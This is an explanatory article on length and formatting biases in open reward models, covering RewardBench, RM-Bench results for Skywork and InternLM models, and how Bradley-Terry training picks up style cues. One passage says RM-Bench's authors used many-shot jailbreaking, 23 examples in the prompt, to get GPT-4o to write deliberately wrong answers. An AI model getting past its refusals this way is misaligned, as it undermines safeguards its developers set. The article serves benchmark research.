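# Stylistic and length biases in top-ranked open reward models

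## Reward models, their rankings and what counts as a style bias

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number meant to track how good the answer is. Companies that train language models use these scores in place of human judges because people could never read all the answers a model produces during training. To make a reward model, developers usually copy an existing language model and train the copy on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair labeled as better. Some developers release their reward models openly, and public leaderboards rank them by how often they give the better answer the higher score. Many of the models near the top come from two Chinese developers, Skywork (owned by the internet company Kunlun) and Shanghai AI Laboratory (which builds the InternLM models).

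Since 2024, several research groups have audited these models for preferences unrelated to correctness. They usually change an answer's style without changing its substance, then check whether the score changes. Extra length, Markdown (the markup behind headings, bold type and bullet lists), a confident tone and even stray spaces between words can all affect the score. Because developers use these scores to select and train other models, the models people use can acquire the same preferences.

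### From an answer to a score

Inside, a reward model is still mostly a language model. It splits the prompt and the answer into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At the final token, the last layer leaves a long list of numbers, h, which serves as the internal representation of the whole exchange. A language model would use h to predict the next token. A reward model has a reward head instead, a final linear layer that turns h into the score:

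r(x, y) = w · h + b

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, w a list of weights as long as h, and b a constant. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examines the internals of one of Skywork's 2024 models, which has 32 layers and an h with 4,096 entries. The head multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the products. That sum combines whatever the network has encoded about facts, length and layout, so a user who sees only the total cannot tell how much each contributed.

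The weights come from training on preference pairs, each made up of a chosen and a rejected answer. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the standard objective from a 1952 model of comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Their model gives every item a positive strength p, and item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the item's score, turns this into

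P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The Bradley–Terry loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If both answers score the same, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by two points, σ is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the whole network, including the head, to reduce the average loss. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so a score of 4.5 means little on its own. The loss also doesn't account for why an answer was chosen, so any feature that helps separate chosen from rejected answers will lower it, even if that feature is unrelated to quality.

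The simplest way to use the score is best-of-N, in which developers sample N answers from a language model and keep the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, not the size of the gaps between them. Best-of-N leaves the language model, which the literature calls the policy, unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning updates it. The policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also use the scores to filter training data. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version in which a team samples many answers to existing prompts, ranks them by score and trains on the best.

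### How the leaderboards work

Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score:

accuracy = (number of pairs with r(x, chosen) > r(x, rejected)) / (number of pairs)

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used leaderboard on this measure. It has 2,985 prompts in four sections (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning), plus a fifth section of older test sets that counts half as much as each of the others. The top model in the paper's table, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 96.9, 76.8, 92.2 and 97.3 per cent in the four main sections and 74.3 per cent on the older sets, for a weighted average of 89.0 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

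Top scores on RewardBench soon passed 90, and the Allen Institute for AI, which runs the leaderboard, made a harder successor. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them unpublished questions from real users. Most prompts have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25 per cent. The format alone lowers scores, because a model that independently won each comparison nine times in ten would beat all three wrong answers only 73 per cent of the time. The final score is the unweighted average over six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (whether the answer stays on the question) and ties. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model earns credit on these for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the gap between right and wrong answers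 wider than the spread among the right ones. Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original.

How well a reward model's rank predicts results depends on how the model is used. Malik and colleagues ran best-of-16 selection with 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and results on downstream tasks. For PPO, the benchmark was mostly useful for ruling out weak reward models, and some high scorers did badly when they and the policy came from different base models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top models on the original RewardBench, higher scores went with poorer results after reinforcement learning.

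The table lists the Chinese models at issue and the main models that researchers compare them with.

| Model | Developer | Date | Base model | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, first generation | Skywork | 2024 | Llama 3.1; Gemma 2 | 8; 27 |
| InternLM2-reward | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2024 | InternLM2 | 7; 20 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (eight models) | Skywork | 2025 | Qwen3; Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 0.6 to 8 |
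| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Nvidia | 2024 | Nemotron-4 | 340 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | Nvidia | 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 70 |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Allen Institute for AI | 2025 | Llama 3.1 Instruct | 8; 70 |
| GRM-2B | university researchers | 2024 | Gemma | 2 |

These models are not independent of one another. The Allen Institute trained its two models on a mixture of its own preference data and Skywork's. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that 16 of RewardBench's top 20 models shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. An audit that finds the same preference in five leaderboard models may therefore have fewer than five separate findings.

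### High accuracy for a bad reason

If the correct answer is also the better formatted one in four out of five test pairs, a model that responds only to formatting will score 80 per cent. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue in *RM-Bench* that the usual way of building tests makes this problem likely. To save money, benchmark makers often take the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so the answers differ in style as well as quality. One RewardBench subset, for example, pairs answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model.

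Lambert and colleagues controlled for length in one chat subset by matching two models whose answers averaged 1,790 and 1,774 characters. More than ten reward models still scored above 90 per cent. Length cannot explain that result, but the subset does not control for layout or tone. They also warned that answer formats in the reasoning section might carry misleading cues.

In the mathematics pairs, the correct solution is a reference text written by a person, and the wrong one comes from a version of GPT-4. Human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed, and *AceMath* (2024) suggests that this difference may partly explain why accuracy on these pairs exceeds 95 per cent. In RewardMATH, a later test, GPT-4 rewrites the correct solution, which then competes with nine wrong ones written by models. Most reward models score around 30 per cent or less on it. Style explains at most part of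 that drop, because the extra wrong solutions also lower chance accuracy from 50 per cent to 10.

RewardBench also has harder pairs, including many code pairs in which the right and wrong programs differ by only a token or two, so their appearance doesn't show which is right. In some Chat Hard pairs, the wrong answer reads well but responds to a related question instead of the one asked. Starling-RM-34B, an early reward model, scored 96.9 per cent on ordinary chat but only 31.3 per cent on these pairs. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so some feature of the wrong answers was raising their scores, though the pairs do not isolate style from other qualities. RM-Bench separates style from correctness more systematically by presenting both right and wrong answers in the same set of styles.

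### Schrödinger's cat

To illustrate the problem, the RM-Bench paper uses three short answers about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. URM-LLaMa-3-8B, an open reward model from neither Skywork nor InternLM, scored the answers.

The first answer correctly explains that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and it scores 4.48. The second changes only "superposition" to "entanglement", a different phenomenon, so the answer is wrong. It scores 4.47. The third keeps the error, adds a trailing clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics", and scores 4.66.

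If the scores lie on the Bradley–Terry scale, σ converts the gaps into preference probabilities:

- Correct against wrong, same length: σ(4.48 − 4.47) = σ(0.01) ≈ 0.502 for the correct answer.
- Wrong with the extra clause against correct: σ(4.66 − 4.48) = σ(0.18) ≈ 0.545 for the wrong answer.
- Wrong with the extra clause against wrong without it: σ(4.66 − 4.47) = σ(0.19) ≈ 0.547 for the longer answer.

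The error lowers the score by 0.01 points and the clause raises it by 0.19. Given these three candidates, best-of-N returns the long wrong answer every time, even though 54.5 per cent sounds like a mild preference. Pairwise accuracy would still count the first comparison as a success, although the lead there is so small that rounding could account for most of it.

### Measuring a style bias

A style bias is a score difference that presentation causes while the correctness and content of the answer stay fixed. The way to look for one is with counterfactual pairs: two versions of one answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single attribute. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define the bias strength of a reward model R towards an attribute as the average difference over many prompts and pairs:

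bias strength = mean of [R(x, answer with the attribute) − R(x, answer without it)]

A positive value means that the attribute raises the score. The second and third cat answers are one such pair, with a difference of 0.19. The pair is imperfect because the extra clause adds a remark as well as length, and a single pair is weak evidence.

Raw bias strengths are a poor basis for comparing models because they are measured in each model's own units, which vary widely. On RewardBench pairs, Nadaf found typical gaps between the better and the worse answer of 4.5 to 9.4 points, depending on the category, for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. A bias of 0.19 would hardly matter in the Skywork model but would be larger than ArmoRM's typical gaps.

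Correlation is easier to measure than bias strength, but it is a different quantity. An analyst can compare the average score of answers with Markdown to the average score of those without. If the answers with Markdown score three points higher, the reason may be that they come from a stronger language model and are more accurate. If removing the Markdown from each answer leaves its score unchanged, the bias strength is zero despite the correlation. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with sentiment. If the negative texts in a dataset also have more typing errors, the simple comparison can show a large effect of sentiment on a model that ignores sentiment.

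Counterfactual pairs avoid this only if the rewrite changes nothing but the attribute being tested, and it rarely does. Researchers usually have a language model do the rewriting, and Reber and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors, whatever they had asked it to change. Comparing the original with the rewrite then measures the effect of the attribute and the corrections together. They therefore rewrite twice. For example, the first rewrite adds the attribute and the second removes it, and they compare the two rewrites, which both have corrected spelling. The side effects cancel if they are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the attribute. They would not cancel if, for instance, adding detail introduced mistakes but removing it did not. Wang and colleagues also rewrite both members of each pair, and they use rewriting models from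 three companies so that one model's habits do not determine the result.

### What if people like detail?

A reward model is supposed to reflect what people prefer, and people may well prefer a fuller answer or a clear layout. When Lambert and colleagues checked the 37 pairs in one difficult chat subset of their benchmark, they found that most involved differences of style, such as short against long, and they kept the labels as long as there was some reason for them. On this view, a model with a positive bias strength may be correctly reflecting what people prefer.

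*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) collected human judgements on 100 counterfactual pairs for each feature it studied and measured how often a model's preference differed from the human majority's. Wang and colleagues use a cheaper substitute for human judgement. They count an attribute as a bias only if it raises the reward and a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tends to prefer the version without it. This excludes features that a reader would welcome. The second model may have its own preferences, however, and the researchers also checked the remaining candidates by hand.

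*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests five reward models, three of them from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. It requires only that length make no difference to the reward when correctness is the same, so that wordiness alone never leads a model to prefer a wrong answer. School mathematics suits this test because a solution can be short or long and still be right.

That standard includes a strong requirement and a weak one. The strong requirement is that short and long correct answers receive the same reward. The objection still applies to it, since some users want to see the working and a small bonus for showing it is not obviously a fault. The weak requirement is that presentation should not make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. This is much harder to dispute, and the model in the cat example fails to meet it.

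## RM-Bench: testing whether substance beats style

RM-Bench measures how often a reward model picks the correct answer when the flawed one is longer or better formatted. Liu and colleagues released it in 2024 and tested nearly 40 models. For each prompt, they produced a correct answer and a flawed one, put both into the same three styles, and compared every version of the correct answer with every version of the flawed one.

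### Making the right and wrong answers

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote most of the right and wrong answers, so that differences between two writers would not reveal which answer was right. The method for obtaining the wrong answers varied by domain.

For chat, RM-Bench began with 519 factual questions from AlpacaEval, a collection of open-ended prompts. GPT-4o answered each question and then rewrote its answer to include an error. To get it to comply, the researchers used many-shot jailbreaking, filling the prompt with 23 examples of behaviour that a model would normally avoid. One example changes a sentence to say that the knee has three cruciate ligaments instead of two. Human annotators then checked that the first answer was correct and that the second contained an error, and the researchers dropped any prompt that failed either check.

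For mathematics and code, the researchers had GPT-4o attempt each problem several times and kept one correct solution and one incorrect one, so the mistakes are ones GPT-4o made unprompted. They checked the mathematics against reference answers and the code with automatic tests. One programming task requires halves to round away from zero, so 14.5 should become 15, but the wrong solution uses Python's built-in rounding function, which returns 14. Because this method keeps only problems that GPT-4o solved on some attempts and missed on others, a reward model with 7 or 8 billion parameters may find many of them hard to judge, whatever the style of the solutions.

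The safety domain has two parts. The first has 157 prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The correct response is to help, and the wrong one is a refusal that GPT-4o wrote under instructions to be overcautious. The second has 284 harmful prompts, about a fifth of the benchmark's 1,327. Here the correct response is GPT-4o's refusal, and the wrong ones come from Llama-3.1-8B-Lexi-Uncensored-V2, which answers requests that most models refuse.

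GPT-4o tends to write long answers with Markdown, so its original responses served as the detailed Markdown versions. The researchers had GPT-4o strip the formatting to make detailed plain-text versions, then summarise those to make concise versions. The table gives average lengths in tokens, in the order concise, plain, Markdown.

| Domain | Prompts | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
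| Chat | 129 | 40, 351, 423 | 40, 406, 489 |
| Safety | 441 | 25, 172, 385 | 29, 183, 438 |
| Mathematics | 529 | 319, 500, 720 | 321, 504, 720 |
| Code | 228 | 503, 628, 664 | 488, 623, 658 |

The contrast in style is much larger in chat than in code. A Markdown answer is more than ten times as long as the concise one in chat, but only about a third longer in code.

### Nine comparisons per prompt

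Three correct versions and three wrong ones make nine pairs for each prompt. Suppose a reward model scores the correct answer 1.0 in the concise style, 2.3 in plain text and 2.6 with Markdown, and scores the wrong answer 0.6, 1.5 and 2.2 in the same styles. These scores produce the following matrix, in which "yes" means the correct answer scores higher.

| Correct answer | Wrong, concise (0.6) | Wrong, plain (1.5) | Wrong, Markdown (2.2) |
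|---|---|---|---|
| Concise (1.0) | yes | no | no |
| Plain (2.3) | yes | yes | yes |
| Markdown (2.6) | yes | yes | yes |

Normal accuracy is the average of the three cells on the diagonal, where both answers have the same style. Easy accuracy is the average of the three cells below the diagonal, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style. In this example, the model scores 3 out of 3 on both. Hard accuracy is the average of the three cells above the diagonal, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The model gets only one of these right, so its Hard accuracy is 33 per cent, even though it makes no mistakes when the styles match. Its average over all nine cells is 78 per cent.

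To score a real model, Liu and colleagues fill in this matrix for every prompt and compute the share of wins in each cell. Their published code counts a win only if the correct answer scores strictly higher, so a tie counts as a mistake.

### What the top models scored in 2024

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, from Skywork's first generation, led the ranking with an average of 70.1 per cent. It scored 89.0 on Easy, 74.7 on Normal and 46.6 on Hard, so it did slightly worse than chance when style was against the correct answer. The paper's abstract gives 46.6 per cent as the performance of "state-of-the-art models", but that is the score of this one model. Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scored 56.1 on Hard, and the two InternLM models, with 20 billion and 7 billion parameters, scored 50.7 and 45.1 respectively.

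These averages combine domains with very different scores. Skywork's model scored 28.4 on Hard mathematics, 30.7 on Hard code and 33.9 on Hard chat, all far below chance, but 93.4 on Hard safety. Without the safety prompts, its Hard average would be 31. InternLM2-20B scored even lower on Hard chat, 23.7, but 67.4 on Hard mathematics. It scored 64.9 on Easy mathematics, so making the correct solution longer and formatted gave it no advantage.

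Upstage's SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct shows the opposite pattern, scoring 57.5 on Easy, 67.6 on Normal and 69.4 on Hard. It was the only model in the top 20 to do better on Hard than on Easy, which suggests a mild preference for short, plain answers. A high Hard score alone is poor evidence that a model ignores style, because a model that always chose the plainer, shorter answer would score 100 on Hard and zero on Easy.

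SOLAR is not a conventional reward model. It is a chat model whose developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs with no separate reward model. Its score for an answer comes from comparing how probable the answer is under the trained model, π, and under a reference model, π_ref, usually the same model before this training:

score = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

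To test whether this kind of score resists style better, Liu and colleagues compared DPO models with ordinary reward models from the Allen Institute's Tülu series, each pair trained on the same dataset. The DPO models averaged 2 to 5 points higher on all four datasets, but this advantage depended on having the reference model. On Hard, they scored higher on three datasets but much lower on the fourth, Nectar (25.4 against 45.4), so DPO does not reduce style bias in every case.

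The choice of dataset mattered more. All four ordinary Tülu reward models had 13 billion parameters and 60,000 training pairs. The one trained on HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons from Anthropic, scored 49.7 on Hard. The one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose between two anonymous models' answers, scored 15.5.

Nemotron-4-340B-Reward rates correctness and verbosity separately. If the separation worked, its correctness rating would be higher for right answers than for wrong ones at any length. The researchers found a clear gap only in the safety domain. In mathematics and code, the correctness ratings of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily even though verbosity was rated separately, so some of the model's errors there probably come from failing to detect mistakes in the answers.

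### Discernment and style pull

A low Hard score can mean that a model gives a lot of weight to style, that it is bad at distinguishing correct responses from incorrect ones, or both. Two estimates made for this reference, not taken from the RM-Bench paper, separate these causes.

Take the correct answer's score minus the wrong answer's score, and assume that over many prompts this gap follows a normal distribution. Use its standard deviation as the unit. When the styles match, the gap has mean d, the model's discernment. When the correct answer has the more elaborate style, the mean rises to d + s, and when the wrong answer has it, the mean falls to d − s. Here s is the style pull. The correct answer wins whenever the gap is above zero, so with Φ as the cumulative normal distribution,

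Normal = Φ(d), Easy = Φ(d + s), Hard = Φ(d − s)

Writing z for Φ⁻¹(accuracy), which converts each accuracy back into a distance from zero, gives

discernment = z(Normal)
style pull = ½ [z(Easy) − z(Hard)]

For Skywork's 2024 model, z is 1.23 for Easy, 0.67 for Normal and −0.09 for Hard. Discernment is 0.67, and style pull is half of 1.31, or 0.66. Because the two are almost equal, a wrong answer with the better style gains about as much from its style as it loses by being wrong, and Hard accuracy is near chance. Both estimates are in standard deviations, so they can be compared across models whose raw scores have different scales.

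| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Discernment | Style pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| InternLM2-20B-reward | 82.6 | 71.6 | 50.7 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| InternLM2-7B-reward | 85.4 | 70.7 | 45.1 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 0.46 | −0.16 |
| Tülu 13B, Chatbot Arena votes | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 0.11 | 1.07 |

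On these estimates, Skywork's model distinguished correct from incorrect responses better than Nemotron did, although its Hard accuracy was almost ten points lower. The two InternLM models were about equally good at making this distinction, and the larger one did better on Hard mainly because style affected it less. The Tülu model could barely distinguish correct from incorrect responses, and its preferences depended almost entirely on style.

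The estimates assume that the gap has the same spread in every cell of the matrix and that style has an equally large effect in both directions. These assumptions are only roughly true. If they held exactly, the z value for Normal would be midway between those for Easy and Hard. For Skywork's model, the Normal value is 0.67, but the midpoint is 0.57. One possible reason is that the effect of style varies from prompt to prompt, which would widen the spread when the styles differ and bring the Easy and Hard z values closer to zero. The single number for style pull also combines the effects of length and Markdown.

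More seriously, the accuracies are averages over four very different domains, and the z value of an average is not the average of the z values. Working from Skywork's scores in each domain gives a different picture:

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard | Discernment | Style pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| Mathematics | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| Code | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
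| Safety | 97.7 | 96.1 | 93.4 | 1.77 | 0.24 |

The near-perfect balance between style and substance thus comes from averaging across domains. Style outweighed substance in chat, mathematics and code, and hardly mattered in safety. Skywork's model judged chat answers well when the styles matched, so style caused most of its errors there. In code, its accuracy was close to chance even when the styles matched, and removing the style bias would have raised its Hard accuracy only to about 57 per cent. A model's style pull also varies by domain. For InternLM2-20B, the same calculation gives 1.07 in chat and −0.03 in mathematics.

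### What changes along with the style

RM-Bench varies two stylistic features, length and Markdown, and Liu and colleagues name others that it doesn't test. For example, one of the Tülu models strongly preferred code with no explanation, and stock phrases such as "think step by step" might also raise a score. A model could show little style bias on RM-Bench and still reward a confident tone.

The three versions differ in content as well as in length and Markdown. GPT-4o was instructed to remove the formatting without changing the content, but correct safety answers shrank from 385 tokens to 172. Asterisks and heading marks are unlikely to make up more than half of an answer. In one of the benchmark's published examples, again on Schrödinger's cat, the Markdown version of the correct answer describes the sealed box, the radioactive atom and the poison, while the plain version leaves out all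 three. Comparing plain text with Markdown therefore tests layout, length and content together.

The concise versions lose still more information, since a 40-token chat answer cannot hold as much as a 351-token one. A long wrong answer compared with a concise correct one may contain several true and useful statements alongside its error. RM-Bench counts any preference for the long answer as a mistake, which is reasonable if correctness comes first, but the model may be rewarding the additional information rather than the length. Hard accuracy in chat therefore probably overstates the effect of style alone. This objection is weaker in mathematics, where a wrong final answer makes the solution wrong even if much of the working is sound.

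The three versions also differ in how many times they were rewritten. The Markdown version is GPT-4o's original, the plain version was rewritten once, and the concise version was rewritten twice. Rewriting models make unrequested changes, so Reber and colleagues compare one rewrite with another, a safeguard RM-Bench lacks. RM-Bench also checks correctness on the original answers, not the rewrites, so the concise version of a wrong answer could in principle leave out the error.

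Answers matched in style still differ somewhat in length. In chat, detailed wrong answers are about 16 per cent longer than detailed correct ones. A model that favours length would therefore lose a few points of Normal accuracy, making it look slightly worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones than it is.

Despite these caveats, the low Hard scores are evidence of a style effect, though its exact size is less certain than its existence. In mathematics, right and wrong solutions come from the same model and have nearly identical lengths within each style, yet Skywork's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 28.4% when the favored style moved from the right solution to the wrong one.

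### One model, two published scores

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports a Hard accuracy of 58.3 per cent for InternLM2-7B, 13 points above the original 45.1. This team, separate from the one behind RM-Bench, tested the publicly released model unchanged. The RM-Bench researchers, Liu and colleagues, had not revised their method in the meantime: their abstract at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025 still gave 46.6 per cent for Skywork's model.

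Most of the gap exists because the two teams averaged the scores differently. The table lists InternLM2-7B's Hard scores by domain, with the average calculated in two ways.

| | Original scores | 2026 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 20.0 | 19.1 |
| Code | 22.8 | 24.9 |
| Mathematics | 67.0 | 66.8 |
| Safety | 70.6 | 76.7 |
| Average, domains weighted equally | 45.1 | 46.9 |
| Average, prompts weighted equally | 58.1 | 58.3 |

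The original paper weights each domain equally. Its safety score is the mean of the two halves, 49.0 and 92.3, although the second half has nearly twice as many prompts. Pooling all prompts gives more weight to mathematics and safety, the two domains where this model does well, and produces a score of 58.1 from the paper's own results. This is easy to do by accident because the published accuracy function averages over whatever list of prompts it receives, so a user who passes it the whole dataset gets the pooled figure.

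A smaller discrepancy is in the number of chat prompts, which the RM-Bench paper gives as 129 in its table of statistics and 183 in its text. The original chat scores fit 183. Skywork's 33.88 per cent, for example, corresponds to 186 wins in the 549 Hard comparisons that 183 prompts produce. The 2026 chat scores fit 129. Even with identical prompts, the scores would probably differ slightly, because model outputs can vary with hardware and numerical precision, as Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes.

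The choice of average affects more than one model. Pooling raises Skywork's score from 46.6 to 51.3, which moves the benchmark's best-known result from just below chance to just above it. It also raises InternLM2-20B's score from 50.7 to 62.3. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper, Liu and colleagues list InternLM2-20B at 62.8, close to the pooled score, but repeat Nemotron's original 56.1, which would be 58.8 if pooled. Their table therefore seems to mix the two methods, so a difference of a few points between an older model and Skywork's newer ones, which score from 54.8 to 93.5 on Hard, may come from the averaging method alone.

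Later results show that the test is not impossibly difficult. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose scores are now in the repository, reached 80.2 on Hard and 93.0 on Hard mathematics. But R1 compares the two answers side by side and uses far more computation on each pair to reason before picking a winner, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a model that rates one answer at a time could do.

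### Does a better score predict a better trained model?

Liu and colleagues compared the RM-Bench accuracy of the four ordinary Tülu reward models with the mathematics, code and safety results of the policies trained on their scores by PPO. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), versus 0.21 (p = 0.51) for the original RewardBench.

That is weak evidence for preferring RM-Bench. The p-values fit a sample of 12 data points, as four models in three domains would give. Even if all 12 were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.55 would run from just below zero to about 0.85, and the difference from 0.21 could easily be due to chance. The researchers also used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy for code, arguing that code usually comes in one consistent style. That is plausible, but choosing the measure separately for each domain makes it easier to find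 a correlation.

All four policies started from the same base model and went through the same training procedure, and the researchers warn that the relationship may not hold elsewhere. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* that existing reward-model benchmarks in general correlate only weakly with the performance of optimised policies. RM-Bench has somewhat more direct support for its narrower purpose, because the Tülu reward models with higher Hard accuracy in chat also produced policies whose ratings depended less on style.

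## How style preferences get into the score during training

In RM-Bench, otherwise similar Tülu reward models differed widely in style bias depending on their training data. Preference pairs can teach a model to favour a style even when none of the labellers cared about style, and a small stylistic imbalance in the pairs is enough.

### Length in the training pairs

In open preference datasets, the preferred answer tends to be the longer one. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, counted how often this happens in three of them. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to questions. In Stack, upvotes on the Stack Exchange sites determined which answer was preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote the better and the worse answer under different instructions. They then trained a reward model on each dataset, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Llama, and measured how strongly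 reward correlated with length within sets of eight answers to the same prompt.

| Dataset | Longer answer chosen | Accuracy | Length–reward correlation | Accuracy, balanced data | Correlation, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

WebGPT has the smallest length imbalance but produced the strongest correlation between length and reward. Always picking the longer answer would score 55.7 per cent on WebGPT, and the trained model scored only six points higher.

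Singhal and colleagues tested whether the imbalance was the cause by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every size of length difference. The correlation disappeared on WebGPT and Stack, but accuracy on WebGPT fell almost to chance, so the original WebGPT model had apparently learned little besides length. The correlation barely changed on RLCD, so the imbalance cannot be the whole explanation.

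The researchers also followed individual pairs of answers through training. For most pairs, the gap between the two scores stayed near zero. When the gap was large, the longer answer usually had the higher score, whether it was labeled as chosen or rejected.

### Why the loss picks up a cue nobody used

Imagine a reward model that can detect only which of two answers is longer, and that gives the longer one β extra points. If the longer answer is the chosen one in a fraction q of the pairs, the average Bradley–Terry loss and its slope are

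L(β) = −q log σ(β) − (1 − q) log σ(−β)

dL/dβ = σ(β) − q

At β = 0 the slope of the loss is 0.5 − q, so when q exceeds one half, raising β lowers the loss. Training raises β until σ(β) = q, at β = log(q / (1 − q)). This value depends only on q, not on the labeller's reason for each choice. WebGPT's 55.7 per cent gives 0.23 points and RLCD's 63.1 per cent gives 0.54.

Real reward models can also detect something of an answer's quality, which limits how much length can add to the score but doesn't remove its effect. Suppose that labellers always choose the correct answer and never consider length, and that correct answers are longer in 80 per cent of pairs. A model that could always recognise correctness would need no other cue. If it recognises correctness in only half the pairs, length is the only cue it has in the rest, and β settles at log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 for those pairs. When this model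 misses an error, it will score a long wrong answer 1.39 points above a short correct one.

More generally, for a feature f whose weight in the score is β, each pair contributes

−(1 − p) × (f(chosen) − f(rejected))

to the slope, where p is the probability that the model already gives to the label. Pairs that the model confidently gets right contribute almost nothing. The weight therefore grows to the extent that the feature predicts the labels that the model cannot yet account for, and length is easy to detect while a subtle mistake in a proof is not.

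This also helps explain how a mild imbalance becomes a strong preference. A weight of 0.23 exactly reproduces the 55.7 per cent preference for longer answers in the WebGPT labels, since σ(0.23) is 0.557. But best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so if nothing else separates two answers, the longer one always wins. The correlation between score and length can also be high even if length is worth only a fraction of a point, because it measures how consistently the score rises with length.

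### Bold type, lists and exclamation marks

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar count for formatting. The table gives the average word count and the percentage of answers with each pattern, first for preferred answers and then for rejected ones.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Words | Bold | Lists | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 192, 160 | 7.6, 4.5 | 38.8, 31.7 | 18.5, 15.8 |
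| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325, 239 | 42.8, 16.8 | 61.7, 50.0 | 23.3, 21.8 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198, 175 | 3.2, 2.6 | 34.5, 27.9 | 22.5, 24.0 |
| RLHFlow, 700,000 pairs | Mixed | 167, 140 | 2.4, 1.7 | 15.0, 10.8 | 15.4, 15.9 |

Bold type and lists are more common among preferred answers in all four datasets, and the gap for bold type in AlpacaEval is very wide. These counts don't establish whether labellers like bold type itself or like the answers of strong models that happen to use it, but a reward model can learn to favour bold type in either case.

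To see whether models learn such associations, Zhang and colleagues took answers containing a pattern, removed the pattern, and recorded how often a model scored the original higher, using 200 pairs per pattern. FsfairX, a reward model trained on the RLHFlow data, chose the version with bold type 95.5 per cent of the time, the list 68.5 per cent, the version with a link 64.5 per cent and the one with an affirmative tone 59.5 per cent. It chose the version with exclamation marks only 28.5 per cent of the time and the one with emoji 15 per cent. The direction of all six preferences matches its training data, where exclamation marks and emoji were slightly rarer among preferred answers. But the strength of the preferences does not match the size of the gaps in the data, since FsfairX almost always chose bold type even though its use differed by less than one percentage point between preferred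 and rejected answers.

In a second comparison, the model's biases match its training data less closely. Zephyr, a DPO model trained on UltraFeedback, favoured exclamation marks in 72 per cent of pairs, although they were slightly rarer in the dataset's preferred answers than in the rejected ones. It also disfavoured bold type, which was slightly more common in the preferred answers. The researchers describe Zephyr's biases as consistent with its data, but their figures support this for only some patterns. What a model learned before preference training may also affect its biases.

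### How few biased pairs it takes

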